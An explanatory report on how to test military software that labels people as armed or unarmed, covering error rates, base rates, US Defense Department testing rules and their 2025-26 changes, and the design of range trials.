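# Testing military systems that classify people as armed or unarmed: rare and ambiguous cases

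## What does a system that labels people armed or unarmed do, and how can it be wrong?

A target recognition system is software that finds objects or people in sensor data and labels each one. Engineers usually call the field automatic target recognition, or ATR. Schachter's *Automatic Target Recognition* (2020), a textbook for people who build these systems, traces their development back to the 1960s. The traditional targets are military vehicles, ships and aircraft, but some systems use images from a video camera or a thermal sensor, which detects heat, to label each person in view as armed or unarmed. The textbook's opening chapter, *Definitions and Performance Measures*, describes almost the same task in a military programme called Dismount Identification Friend or Foe. A person on foot counted as identified once the system had determined that he was carrying a large weapon and not a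 length of lumber or a farm tool.

Before a force accepts such a system, testers have to estimate how often it mislabels people. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because labeling an unarmed person as armed harms different people than labeling an armed person as unarmed. The worst mistakes may also occur in encounters that are rare or that the sensor captures poorly.

### From the sensor to the label

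The sensor turns the scene into a grid of numbers. The software then looks for patches that might be a person or a weapon, separates each patch from its background, measures it and assigns a label. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) describes these steps in a review of ten years of work in US Army laboratories. Newer detectors run several of the steps together. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, used in most of the recent work on detecting weapons, passes the image through one neural network that draws boxes around objects and labels them at the same time.

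The misses at each step add up. If the software finds 87% of the people in view and recognises the weapon on 90% of the armed people it finds, it identifies only 78% of the armed people in view. A tester who scores only the labelling step, using pictures already cropped around a person, will report 90%.

The amount of detail the sensor records of the weapon matters as much as the software. Ratches and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that John Johnson worked out in the 1950s for human observers. A person needs one line pair (a dark stripe and a light one, so at least two pixels) across the narrowest dimension of an object to detect it, four to recognise what kind of thing it is, and eight to identify it. For someone half a metre wide, eight line pairs are sixteen pixels, each covering about three centimetres, which is more than the thickness of a rifle barrel. By the same rule, recognising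 the rifle itself, if it is five centimetres thick, requires pixels that each cover about six millimetres. The rule may not hold for software, since Johnson derived it from human eyes, but the arithmetic explains why a picture can be good enough to show a person and still contain very little detail about what the person is holding.

Developers often discard some of that detail themselves to save computing time. The drone system in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) shrinks every image to 640 by 640 pixels, including originals up to 2,000 pixels wide. A person 30 pixels wide in the largest originals is fewer than ten pixels wide in the image the detector processes.

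Each label comes with a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, which developers tend to read as a probability. *Optimizing Performance of Real-time Detection and Classification for Military Personnel and Weapons* (Parcell, Choi and Starling, 2024), for example, explains a score of 0.28 on a box as the model being 28% certain that the box contains a gun. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, this reading holds only if the training images and the images seen in use are random samples of the same population, and many systems compute the score as though every class were equally common. That assumption of equal frequency can be badly wrong for weapons. Suppose a score of 0.8, or odds of four to one, is correct where half the people in view are armed. Where only one person in twenty is armed, the odds before anyone looks at the image are nineteen times lower, so the same image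 gives odds of four to nineteen, a probability of about 17%.

The system reports "armed" when its score is above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Parcell and colleagues, whose system was meant to alert soldiers who watch surveillance video, listed choosing the threshold for an alert as future work.

### Cueing an operator or triggering an action

In aided target recognition, the system marks the suspected weapon on a screen, and an operator confirms or rejects it before anything happens. In a fully autonomous system, the label triggers the next step without anyone's approval. Ratches and colleagues give the example of a missile that picks its target after launch, so a human may never see the image. In 1997 they called acceptable autonomous operation an unattainable goal. In 2020 Schachter wrote that humans still made the final decision with most current systems, though his last chapter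 covers weapons that detect, recognise and attack on their own.

An error has different consequences depending on whether the system cues an operator or triggers action. An operator who gets a false report of a weapon can look again and dismiss it, though this takes some attention. A weapon the system misses is harder for the operator to catch, because the cues are meant to spare him from watching everything. When the system triggers action, nobody checks the label first.

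The operator may not remove most of the false reports. Schachter expects that if the software recognises targets better than people do, they will defer to it and stay in the loop only as ethical cover. A test with real operators can measure whether they defer. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to plan on the error rate of the software alone.

### The two errors and the threshold

The system makes a *false armed label* when it labels an unarmed person armed. The rate of this error is the share of unarmed people labeled armed. A *missed weapon* occurs when the system labels an armed person unarmed, and its rate is the share of armed people labeled unarmed. In machine learning, *recall* is the share of armed people whom the system labels armed, which equals one minus the rate of missed weapons. *Precision* is the share of "armed" labels that are correct.

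Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both have the number of correctly labelled armed people as their numerator. Recall divides it by the number of armed people present, and precision divides it by the number of "armed" labels the system produces. An operator who sees an alert wants to know the precision, while someone whom an undetected gunman might shoot cares more about recall. For an unarmed person in front of the camera, the most useful measure is the share of unarmed people labelled armed, which neither recall nor precision gives.

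A *confusion matrix* counts the people in each combination of truth and label. It has four cells here, because each person is either armed or unarmed and is labeled as one or the other. Each row of the table below shows the four cells for one of three threshold settings on an imaginary system that labeled 10,000 people, of whom 500 were actually armed.

| Threshold | Armed, labelled armed | Armed, labelled unarmed (missed weapons) | Unarmed, labelled armed (false armed labels) | Unarmed, labelled unarmed | Recall | Precision |
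|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 350 | 150 | 95 | 9,405 | 70% | 79% |
| Middle | 450 | 50 | 475 | 9,025 | 90% | 49% |
| Low | 490 | 10 | 1,425 | 8,075 | 98% | 26% |

The software is the same in all three rows. Lowering the threshold from high to low means 140 fewer missed weapons and 1,330 more unarmed people labelled "armed". The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed in the 1950s, plots the share of armed people caught against the share of unarmed people falsely labelled, for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold selects a different point on the curve, whereas better software moves the whole curve. Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about how many false armed labels one missed weapon is worth. A buyer therefore learns very little from recall quoted without the matching rate of false armed labels. *Definitions and Performance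 Measures* gives the example of a system that reports a target at every pixel and so detects 100% of targets.

### The base rate

In the middle row, the system correctly labels 90% of the 500 armed people, or 450, and wrongly labels only 5% of the 9,500 unarmed people as armed, or 475. More than half of the 925 people it labels armed are therefore unarmed.

The cause is the *base rate*, the share of people in view who are in fact armed, here 5%. Unarmed people outnumber armed ones by nineteen to one, so a small fraction of them is still a crowd. In general,

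precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + rate of false armed labels × (1 − base rate)].

If the people and viewing conditions were alike in two places, recall and the rate of false armed labels would be the same in both, but precision would still depend on the share of people who are armed. In a staged trial with 5,000 armed and 5,000 unarmed actors, the same system would produce 4,500 correct "armed" labels and 250 false ones, a precision of 95%. In a market where 50 out of 10,000 people carry a weapon, it would produce 45 correct labels and about 498 false ones, a precision of 8%.

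By the same formula, for nine in ten "armed" labels to be right in the original example at the same recall, the system could mislabel only 50 unarmed people instead of 475. That is about 0.5% of unarmed people rather than 5%, and verifying a rate that low takes many more encounters.

An *encounter* here means one person observed on one occasion, and all these counts should use encounters rather than video frames. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that one rock can produce 30 false alarms per second of video, and asks whether a tester should score it once or many times. A man who carries a camera tripod past the sensor for ten seconds appears in 300 frames at 30 frames per second, but he is one encounter, so a system that mislabels him in every frame has made one mistake.

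*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a surveillance system, built at a Romanian military academy, that detects weapons among other things. Because object detectors occasionally produce false positives with high confidence scores, the system raises an alarm only if a detection persists over several frames. For fire and smoke, a series of filters that included this check cut the false-alarm rate from 52% to 4%. The check should help most with brief errors, such as noise that looks like a gun for an instant, and much less with a tripod that looks like a rifle in every frame.

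### What published tests have measured

The study by Parcell and colleagues, from the US Military Academy at West Point, appeared in the *ITEA Journal*, a periodical for people who test military equipment. It used YOLOv5, an older detector that in its original form has a label for "person" but none for guns. The researchers retrained it on 4,000 images and tested it on another 1,000. All 5,000 came from 343 YouTube videos, so the test set held far fewer than 1,000 independent encounters. With the standard training settings, the system found 50% of the guns and 73% of the people. The researchers then varied the image resolution during training, started from a network already trained to recognize everyday objects, and froze its first ten layers to preserve that earlier training. With these changes, the system found 66% of the guns and 87% of the people.

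The article also uses the term "false positive rate" for what is actually the miss rate. It defines the rate as one minus recall and describes it as the share of guns that the system leaves undetected or misclassifies. For the improved system this works out at 34%, which does not measure how many unarmed people the system would label armed. The researchers knew about that problem too, and planned to reduce false alerts by adding images of people holding cameras in a shooting stance and of soldiers with brooms or sticks.

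In a newer study, *Design of a Security Concept Utilizing BVLOS Flights and YOLO-Based Object Detection*, Bacik, Hric and Perdukova (2025) found no verified set of labelled aerial images of armed people, so they made their own. Small drones filmed actors moving about with a gas gun, outdoors from heights of two to five metres. This gave about 500 images, which they expanded to some 1,200 by rotating, recolouring and otherwise altering them. Their preferred version of YOLO11 reached a precision of 0.858 and a recall of 0.806.

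The 80.6% and 66% figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not show progress. The Slovak figure averages over people and guns, and people are the easier class; the researchers noticed that the system's confidence was clearly lower for guns. It is also the best value from 200 rounds of training, during which recall mostly stayed around 0.75. A gun is also far easier to see from a drone five metres up than from one at a few hundred metres. The precision figure depends on the mix of objects in the staged images, for the base-rate reason already given. Like the West Point study, this one scores boxes around people and boxes around guns. It does not report how often unarmed people are falsely labelled armed, which is what an acceptance test would most need to know.

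*Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of false labels. The researchers' first detector mistook a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer for firearms. They also show a student's book mistaken for a gun, an error that disappears once the software takes the holder's posture into account. Misses occurred when a hand covered the gun, someone stood in the way, or the image was poor. On a summary score from 0 to 1, this detector scored 0.410 over all objects and 0.153 on small ones. The researchers eventually gathered 9,500 images, of which they list 50 as benign. Fifty images can reveal some objects that confuse a detector, but not how often such objects will turn up among thousands of unarmed people.

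### Rare, ambiguous and poorly seen

A *rare case* is a kind of encounter that seldom occurs in a random sample of the system's use. An encounter at long range with someone carrying a shovel on his shoulder across open ground may be one. Suppose that 50 of the 9,500 unarmed people in the example are seen in encounters like this, and that the system labels all of them armed. These errors raise the overall rate of false armed labels by only about half a percentage point, so a tester who looks at that rate would hardly notice them.

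In an *ambiguous case*, the sensor data fit both an armed and an unarmed person. For example, a rifle and tent poles both look like a long bundle when wrapped in a blanket. Rarity and ambiguity often occur together, but they are separate problems. A crossbow in plain view at ten metres is rare but easy to identify, while a distant figure holding something long and thin may be a common sight even though nobody can tell from the image what the object is. Longer testing will eventually turn up more crossbows, but training cannot recover a difference that the sensor did not record.

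Datasets can leave out ambiguous cases before testing starts. *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) offers drone images with separate classes for soldiers and other people. Real pictures of soldiers from operational drones were scarce, so Shatnawi generated soldiers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. He selected the civilian pictures to keep civilians visually distinct from the soldiers. That makes sense for teaching a network two classes, but as a test set it would make any system look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out the civilians the system is most likely to mistake for soldiers.

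Even with a clear view, the correct label can be uncertain because people disagree about what counts as a weapon. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) treats iron, wooden and plastic rods as weapons, while the Dismount programme used lumber as a harmless decoy.

*Low-information setting* has two senses. In one, the sensor evidence is poor because there are few pixels on the person, something blocks the view, or the view is too short. If a man crosses a gap between two walls in half a second, a camera running at 30 frames per second records him in fifteen frames, some of them blurred, and a system that needs several good frames before it labels him may never do so. Scoring rules can exclude these encounters from the results. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes test databases in which the system is not penalized for failing to detect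 certain targets, including those that are out of range, mostly obscured or impossible to make out by eye. This is fair to the developer, who cannot be blamed for what the sensor did not capture. But soldiers who rely on the system will also meet the people whose weapons are hardest to see, and the published rate of missed weapons leaves those people out.

In the other sense, data about the place of use is lacking. The pictures may be sharp, but nobody has recorded how people there dress, what tools they carry or how they carry them. An ROC curve describes one test set, and according to the same chapter, no threshold is sure to deliver a chosen level of performance on new data. A threshold that gave 5% false armed labels on a desert range could give a quite different rate in a farming district at harvest, when many people in view carry long-handled tools over their shoulders.

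## What do military rules require before such a system is accepted?

The buyer's rules determine whether anyone tries the system in that farming district before soldiers rely on it. In the United States, most of the relevant rules are in two Department of Defense documents: *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), commonly called Directive 3000.09, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of systems that use AI. Neither contains a maximum error rate.

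### Two kinds of test and a legal review

In *developmental testing*, engineers check whether a system meets its specification while they can still change the system. They might run stored images through the software, or film actors at measured distances. In *operational testing*, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it helps the troops do their job. Software that scores well on stored images can still fail operational testing, for example because it raises so many alerts that operators stop looking at them.

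Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, separately requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. It does not prescribe a method for this legal review. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own policies, including Directive 3000.09, require a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

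Lawyers need test results to review such a system. The law of war forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a military target, and a lawyer can hardly judge whether the system is one of them without knowing how often it mistakes farm tools for rifles. Even perfectly accurate labels would not settle the question, because a shopkeeper with a shotgun may be a civilian and a soldier may be unarmed.

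In the United States, different officials are responsible for each step:

| Step | Who does the work | Who oversees it or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Mostly the programme office and its contractor | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also approves the test strategy of some major programmes |
| Operational testing | The test agency of the service that is buying the system | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who approves the plans of major programmes and others on an oversight list |
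| Legal review | Lawyers for the service or agency that is buying the weapon | That service or agency, with the department's General Counsel for weapons that need senior review |
| Senior review (some autonomous weapons only) | A working group of officials, which advises | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding |
| Decision to proceed | The programme manager, who presents the case | The "milestone decision authority", an official whose rank depends on the programme |

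The test offices inform the decision to proceed but do not make it. A software kit for existing cameras might also be too small to get onto the oversight list. In that case, the service that wants the kit largely decides how thoroughly to test it.

### Testing under Directive 3000.09

The directive's requirements depend on how the software's labels are used. A surveillance camera that alerts a guard is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it. If the same software runs on an armed drone and points out people to an operator, who then chooses the target, the drone is a *semi-autonomous* weapon. It must meet the directive's testing requirements but does not need senior review. If the drone can fire on people it labels armed without an operator choosing them, it is an *autonomous* weapon and needs senior review as well. The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those used against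 "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people.

Exempting the drone that only cues an operator from the senior review makes sense if operators check the labels. If they defer to the software, as Schachter expects, the two drones will make much the same mistakes, but only one will have been reviewed.

The Department of Defense directive sets testing requirements that apply however the department buys the weapon. Testers must carry out realistic developmental and operational tests, look for unanticipated behaviour, and account for opponents who adapt. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. If the developer changes the weapon after its initial operational test, the change needs testing too.

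The purpose is to minimise *unintended engagements*, which include any use of force against people whom commanders or operators did not intend to target. An example is a drone shooting a farmer because its software mistook his hoe for a rifle. The glossary defines minimising as reducing the probability and consequences of such engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but does not define an acceptable level.

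For weapons that need the senior review, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve before formal development starts. They check that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets, and that the planned tests are strict enough given the harm an unintended engagement could cause. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the three officials check that the tests and the legal review have been done.

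In cases of urgent military need, any of these officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. If the review is waived, the testing duties and the legal review still apply, since they are in other parts of the directive, but senior officials no longer check whether the testing was good enough.

How much protection the senior review gives is unclear. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one (Breaking Defense, 2023). According to the outlet, this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review or that officials had granted waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the department's revised 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

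### The testing manual

The manual applies more widely than the directive because it also covers AI-enabled systems that are not weapons, such as the surveillance camera that alerts a guard.

The Department of Defense manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset. Developers teach the software with *training* data and adjust its settings with *validation* data, which come from the same population. Developers and testers share a *test* dataset and use it to measure the finished model. The testers also have their own *independent test* dataset, which they withhold from the developers.

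Withholding the data matters because a developer who can see the test images can tune the software to them. Repeated attempts can weaken this protection even if the images stay secret. The manual allows developers to retrain a model until it reaches the required scores, and it does not limit how often they may submit a new version to the independent test. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad versions passes is about 40%. The manual calls for the independent dataset to grow over time, which helps if testers score new versions on encounters that were not used to test earlier ones.

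The independent dataset must have "no common instance" with the other three, but the manual does not define an instance. If it means an image, two neighbouring frames of the same man with the same tripod could be split between the independent dataset and one of the others, and the test would partly measure memorisation. The West Point researchers' video images show that this is a real problem. Testers can avoid it by keeping all images from the same encounter, or better still the same location, in one dataset.

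The independent dataset must also include *out-of-distribution* examples, which differ from anything in the training data. For software trained on people in summer clothes, these might be people in long winter coats. The manual does not specify what share of the dataset these examples should make up, though the share can greatly change the result. For example, a system might mislabel as armed 1% of unarmed people in familiar settings and 20% in unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of the unarmed people in the test are in unfamiliar settings, the overall error rate for unarmed people is 2.9%. If half are, it is 10.5%. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting the two rates separately.

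The manual requires test strategies to include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", plus others to suit the mission. *Accuracy* is the share of all labels that are correct, and it is a poor guide when few people are armed. At its middle threshold, the imaginary system in the earlier table labelled 9,475 of 10,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 94.75%. A system that labelled everyone unarmed would reach 95% but identify none of the armed people. None of the three named metrics gives the share of unarmed people labelled armed. Readers cannot calculate this share from precision and recall alone, but they can if the testers also report accuracy, with all three metrics covering the same people at the same threshold. A programme can report the share as an extra metric, but the manual does not require it to.

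The manual covers rare cases mainly in its rules on simulation. It requires the test strategy to include modelling and simulation to support the testing of "infrequent and dangerous conditions", and a plan for validating the simulation. It also allows the independent dataset to contain real images, synthetic images or both. A programme could therefore follow the rules even if that dataset had no real images of an unarmed person carrying something long and thin.

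The manual covers operators more thoroughly. It requires testers to evaluate the software and its operators together, including whether operators can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

The manual does not cover reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), generative AI or "other advanced types". The department plans to add them once it has mature procedures for testing them. The manual covers the detectors described so far because they learn from labelled examples, but it may not cover their successors. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration in California by the start-up Scout AI. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. One drone destroyed a truck without human intervention during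 the attack. The system appears to fall into the excluded category because the company builds on the same kind of large model that runs chatbots.

The manual sets out what testers must do, and separate guidebooks explain how, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre. The practical advice for developmental testing is in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). On the Department of Defense web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office that issued the guidebook calls comprehensive testing "challenging" for many AI components and describes the necessary methods and tools as still emerging.

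### What follows from having no required error rate

The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but does not state those thresholds or set any other numerical standard. The manual refers to "required performance metrics", which each programme defines in its own requirements. It also requires the independent dataset to cover the conditions of use "with statistical significance", but gives no significance level.

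The acceptable error rate should depend on how the system is used. Mislabeling 1% of unarmed people as armed might be tolerable for a camera that alerts a guard. In a market with 10,000 people, nearly all of them unarmed, the same rate would cause an autonomous weapon to target about a hundred unarmed people.

But without a common number, each programme has to write its own acceptance test and can easily write a weak one. If the test requires only 95% accuracy, a system that labels everyone unarmed will pass when at least 95% of the people tested are unarmed. If the test allows at most 1% false armed labels but sets no confidence level, testers could show the system 20 unarmed people, see no errors and accept it. A system that falsely labels 5% of unarmed people as armed would pass that test 36% of the time. A sound requirement has to state the highest tolerable rate for each error, the confidence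 the test must provide, and the kinds of encounter in which the rate must hold.

"Passed operational testing" can therefore mean very different things for two systems that both complied with the rules. The lawyers and senior officials who read the test reports also have no departmental standard to compare them with.

NATO's published rule is shorter and no more exact. In the alliance's 2021 AI strategy, the allies committed to giving AI applications well-defined uses and to testing their safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout their life, partly through NATO's certification procedures. The wording is close to the American principle of reliability, which Directive 3000.09 repeats. NATO's rule does not mention a withheld test dataset or set an error rate.

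### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its earlier staff. He argued that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons. The directive and the manual still make the office responsible for approving the same plans and setting the same standards.

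The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists "assurance", meaning that AI systems should be reliable, robust and controllable, among the memorandum's four pillars and mentions plans for an AI test range. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) nevertheless describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

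Lawyers disagreed about how far the update should or would go. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) raised the possibility of a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) preferred to update the existing definitions. Even a small change of wording could matter, because those definitions determine which systems need the senior review.

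The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon had still not published a new version at the end of that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper *Adevărul* based on *Washington Post* reporting. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules. The same article reports that the United States and Russia got negotiators at United Nations talks in Geneva in September to remove several provisions from draft international rules, which hints at the US government's thinking. One provision would have required autonomous weapons to work predictably and safely, and another would have required a person to verify targets that AI had identified.

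*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of the department's targeting doctrine that foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If that changes, operators will see fewer of the false "armed" labels before they have consequences.

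On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for it. The military plans to use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to decide which systems to expand, according to Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

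According to a law firm's account in the National Law Review, the office that manages unmanned systems, which leads Project Agincourt, would likely handle developmental testing, and a joint task force would handle operational testing. The task force would also handle training and deployment, so the organisation that deploys a system would judge whether it was ready. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. It is unclear how much say the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would keep.

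A memo of 30 November set the project's next deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They cover career fields, talks with Congress about purchasing powers, and the choice of a commander. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027. None of the deadlines Vincent lists concerns a test standard.

A Pentagon policy on counter-drone weapons shows what faster approval can involve. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and use relevant earlier test data to speed up comparable decisions, according to an announcement reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled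 counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the policy in November. The policy does not apply to software that labels people. If the department extended the approach to such software, officials would have to decide whether data from a trial on a desert range was "relevant" to using the software in a farming district at harvest.

### Faster fielding and independent testing

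Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that war now changes faster than the process for buying weapons, and he points to Ukraine. By the time a year-long test ends, the developer may have replaced the software several times and the enemy may have changed tactics. Delay can also get soldiers killed, because without a useful warning system they may be shot by someone it would have spotted. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, thinks the United States has to adopt military AI to stay competitive, but he also stresses how hard it is to verify that such models are reliable.

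Some of the delay may come from rules that are poorly suited to these systems. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends adapting test safety policies to autonomous systems because they pose a different risk to human life than crewed vehicles do. It also warns that technical measures may not match performance in operations, which is a reason to give soldiers a system early.

Using combat as the test gives very little information about how often unarmed people are labeled as armed. After a strike, it may be impossible to tell whether the man killed was holding a rifle or a tripod. Nobody counts the unarmed people whom the software correctly ignored, so even a complete list of mistakes would not yield an error rate. And if the department expands the systems that find the most targets, developers have a reason to lower the threshold for labeling someone armed, which would put more unarmed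 people at risk.

The argument for speed is therefore much stronger for failures that users notice than for those they may miss. When jamming brings down a drone, its crew knows at once and can demand a fix. When the software misclassifies an unarmed farmer as armed, the unit may never find out, and the farmer had no say in the purchase. Someone who neither built nor requested the system has to look for such errors.

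Independent testers can score a new version of the software in hours once they have a good set of withheld encounters. Most of the time goes into collecting those encounters and establishing who was armed in each one, which usually requires a test range.

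## What can a range trial show?

On a test range, testers know who is armed because they handed out the weapons. They can score every label the system produces, which is seldom possible in combat. They can also stage the same encounter twice, changing only the light or the object, to find out what causes an error. The drawback is that everyone in front of the sensor is a role-player, and the testers chose what he wears, what he carries and where he walks.

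### Choosing what to stage

Testers begin with the operating conditions, such as range and light, and pick a few settings for each. Every combination of settings is one cell of the *test matrix*. The last column of the table below shows how quickly the number of cells grows as testers add conditions to a small imaginary trial.

| Operating condition | Settings | Cells so far |
|---|---|---|
| Object carried | Rifle, pistol, shovel, camera tripod, length of pipe, nothing | 6 |
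| Range | 100, 300 or 600 metres | 18 |
| Light | Day, dusk or night | 54 |
| Posture | Standing, walking or kneeling | 162 |
| Side facing the sensor | Front, back, left or right | 648 |
| Clothing | Close-fitting, loose or a long coat | 1,944 |
| Background | Open ground, a wall or bushes | 5,832 |

If an encounter takes two minutes, staging each of the first 162 cells ten times takes 54 hours. Doing the same for all 5,832 cells takes 243 eight-hour days, so testers have to leave most combinations out.

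In his US Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, Higdon (2001) criticised the usual time-saving method of varying one factor at a time. He recommended *design of experiments*, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing combinations of factors so that a limited number of runs reveals as much as possible.

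An invented example with three factors shows the difference. A man with a shovel is near or far, it is day or night, and he holds the shovel in his hands or over his shoulder. Suppose the system labels him armed in 2% of encounters, except when he is far away at night, when it labels him armed in 40% however he holds the shovel. A tester who varies one factor at a time starts with the man near, in daylight, with the shovel in his hands, and then changes the range, the light and the grip separately. None of those four combinations has the man far away at night, so the tester measures 2% every time and misses the problem.

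A *full factorial* design stages all eight combinations and finds it. A *half fraction* stages only four, chosen so that every pair of settings occurs once:

- near, day, over the shoulder
- far, day, in the hands
- near, night, in the hands
- far, night, over the shoulder

This takes no more encounters than varying one factor at a time, and it includes the bad combination. But it can mislead the tester about the cause. The two shoulder encounters average 21% and the two hand-held ones average 2%, so the grip seems to matter when it does not. Higdon also recommended collecting data in rounds, and a second round with the other four combinations would correct the mistake.

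Higdon recommended analyzing the results with *logistic regression*, which uses all the encounters at once to estimate how much each factor changes the odds of an error. Testers can then estimate the error rate for a combination of factors they staged only a few times. The accuracy of that estimate depends on whether the factors combine as the model assumes. Higdon demonstrated the method on scores he had simulated from a logistic model, so he could show that it saves effort when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds for real systems.

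The overall error rate from a test matrix depends on how often the testers include each object and on the share of unfamiliar settings. Testers should therefore report the rate for each object separately. To combine the rates, they need to know how common each object is where soldiers will use the system.

### Running the trial

Next, the testers assign people and objects to cells, preferably at random. If the tallest actor always carries the rifle, software can score well by recognising tall people. If all the armed encounters take place in the morning, a thermal system may appear to recognise weapons when it is detecting ground temperature.

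The US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate ran one of the better-documented trials of this kind. *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments* (Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues, 2010) describes how seven actors took turns playing three friendly troops, three hostile fighters and three civilians. The troops and fighters carried rifles or shoulder-fired launchers. The civilians carried things that look similar from a distance: a broom or walking stick, a shovel or stack of pipes, and a reporter's microphone boom or shoulder camera. Each actor walked around a small square for about ten seconds so that the sensors recorded him from every side.

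Rotating the actors kept observers from using an actor's build or walk as a clue, but clothing remained a clue because each role had its own outfit. Everyone in full military uniform had a weapon, and everyone in a hard hat had a shovel or pipes. That suited the laboratory, which wanted to know whether people could recognise the roles. But software that labels people armed or unarmed could pass such a test by recognising clothes, so its acceptance test should include some people in uniform carrying shovels and some in hard hats carrying rifles.

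A clerk then has to record the ground truth by logging each actor, object and start time. A close-up camera that is not connected to the system films the encounter so that testers can check the log. If one in every 200 people logged as carrying a shovel actually had a rifle, even a perfect system would seem to have a false-armed rate of 0.5%, which is the entire error allowance in the earlier example, where nine in ten "armed" labels had to be right.

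The trial should also be blind. The developer hands over a fixed version of the software and does not see the schedule. The people who check the ground truth do not see the system's labels. If operators take part, they should not know how many role-players are armed. Operators who learn that half the people on the range are armed will accept "armed" labels more readily than they would in a market where almost nobody is armed.

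Testers score each encounter once, by a rule they set beforehand. The rule should match whatever makes the real system alert an operator or act. For example, the system might label an unarmed man with a tripod as "armed" in only three of 300 frames. That counts as an error if a single "armed" label triggers an alert, but not if an alert requires a majority of frames.

The rule also has to cover people the system never finds. If one of them is armed, that is a missed weapon. Unarmed people the system doesn't find can't be falsely labeled armed, so the false-armed rate can look excellent at long range only because the system fails to find many people. Testers should therefore report the share of people found alongside the false-armed rate.

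A trial can be smaller than its image count suggests. *DEF-YOLO* (2025) presents a dataset of 6,000 thermal images for detecting concealed weapons, but they show only 25 people, an average of 240 images each. *Firearm Detection and Segmentation Using an Ensemble of Semantic Neural Networks* (2020) reports a test on 48 video images of one person holding an AR-15 rifle, with 16 images for each of three positions and the rifle turned to different angles. This is a reasonable check of whether the software can handle different angles, but it covers only one person and one rifle. Nobody in the video was unarmed, so the test cannot measure how often the software labels unarmed people as armed. Trials that send the same few actors past the sensor many times also lack variety, though less severely.

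### What radar tests of vehicles found

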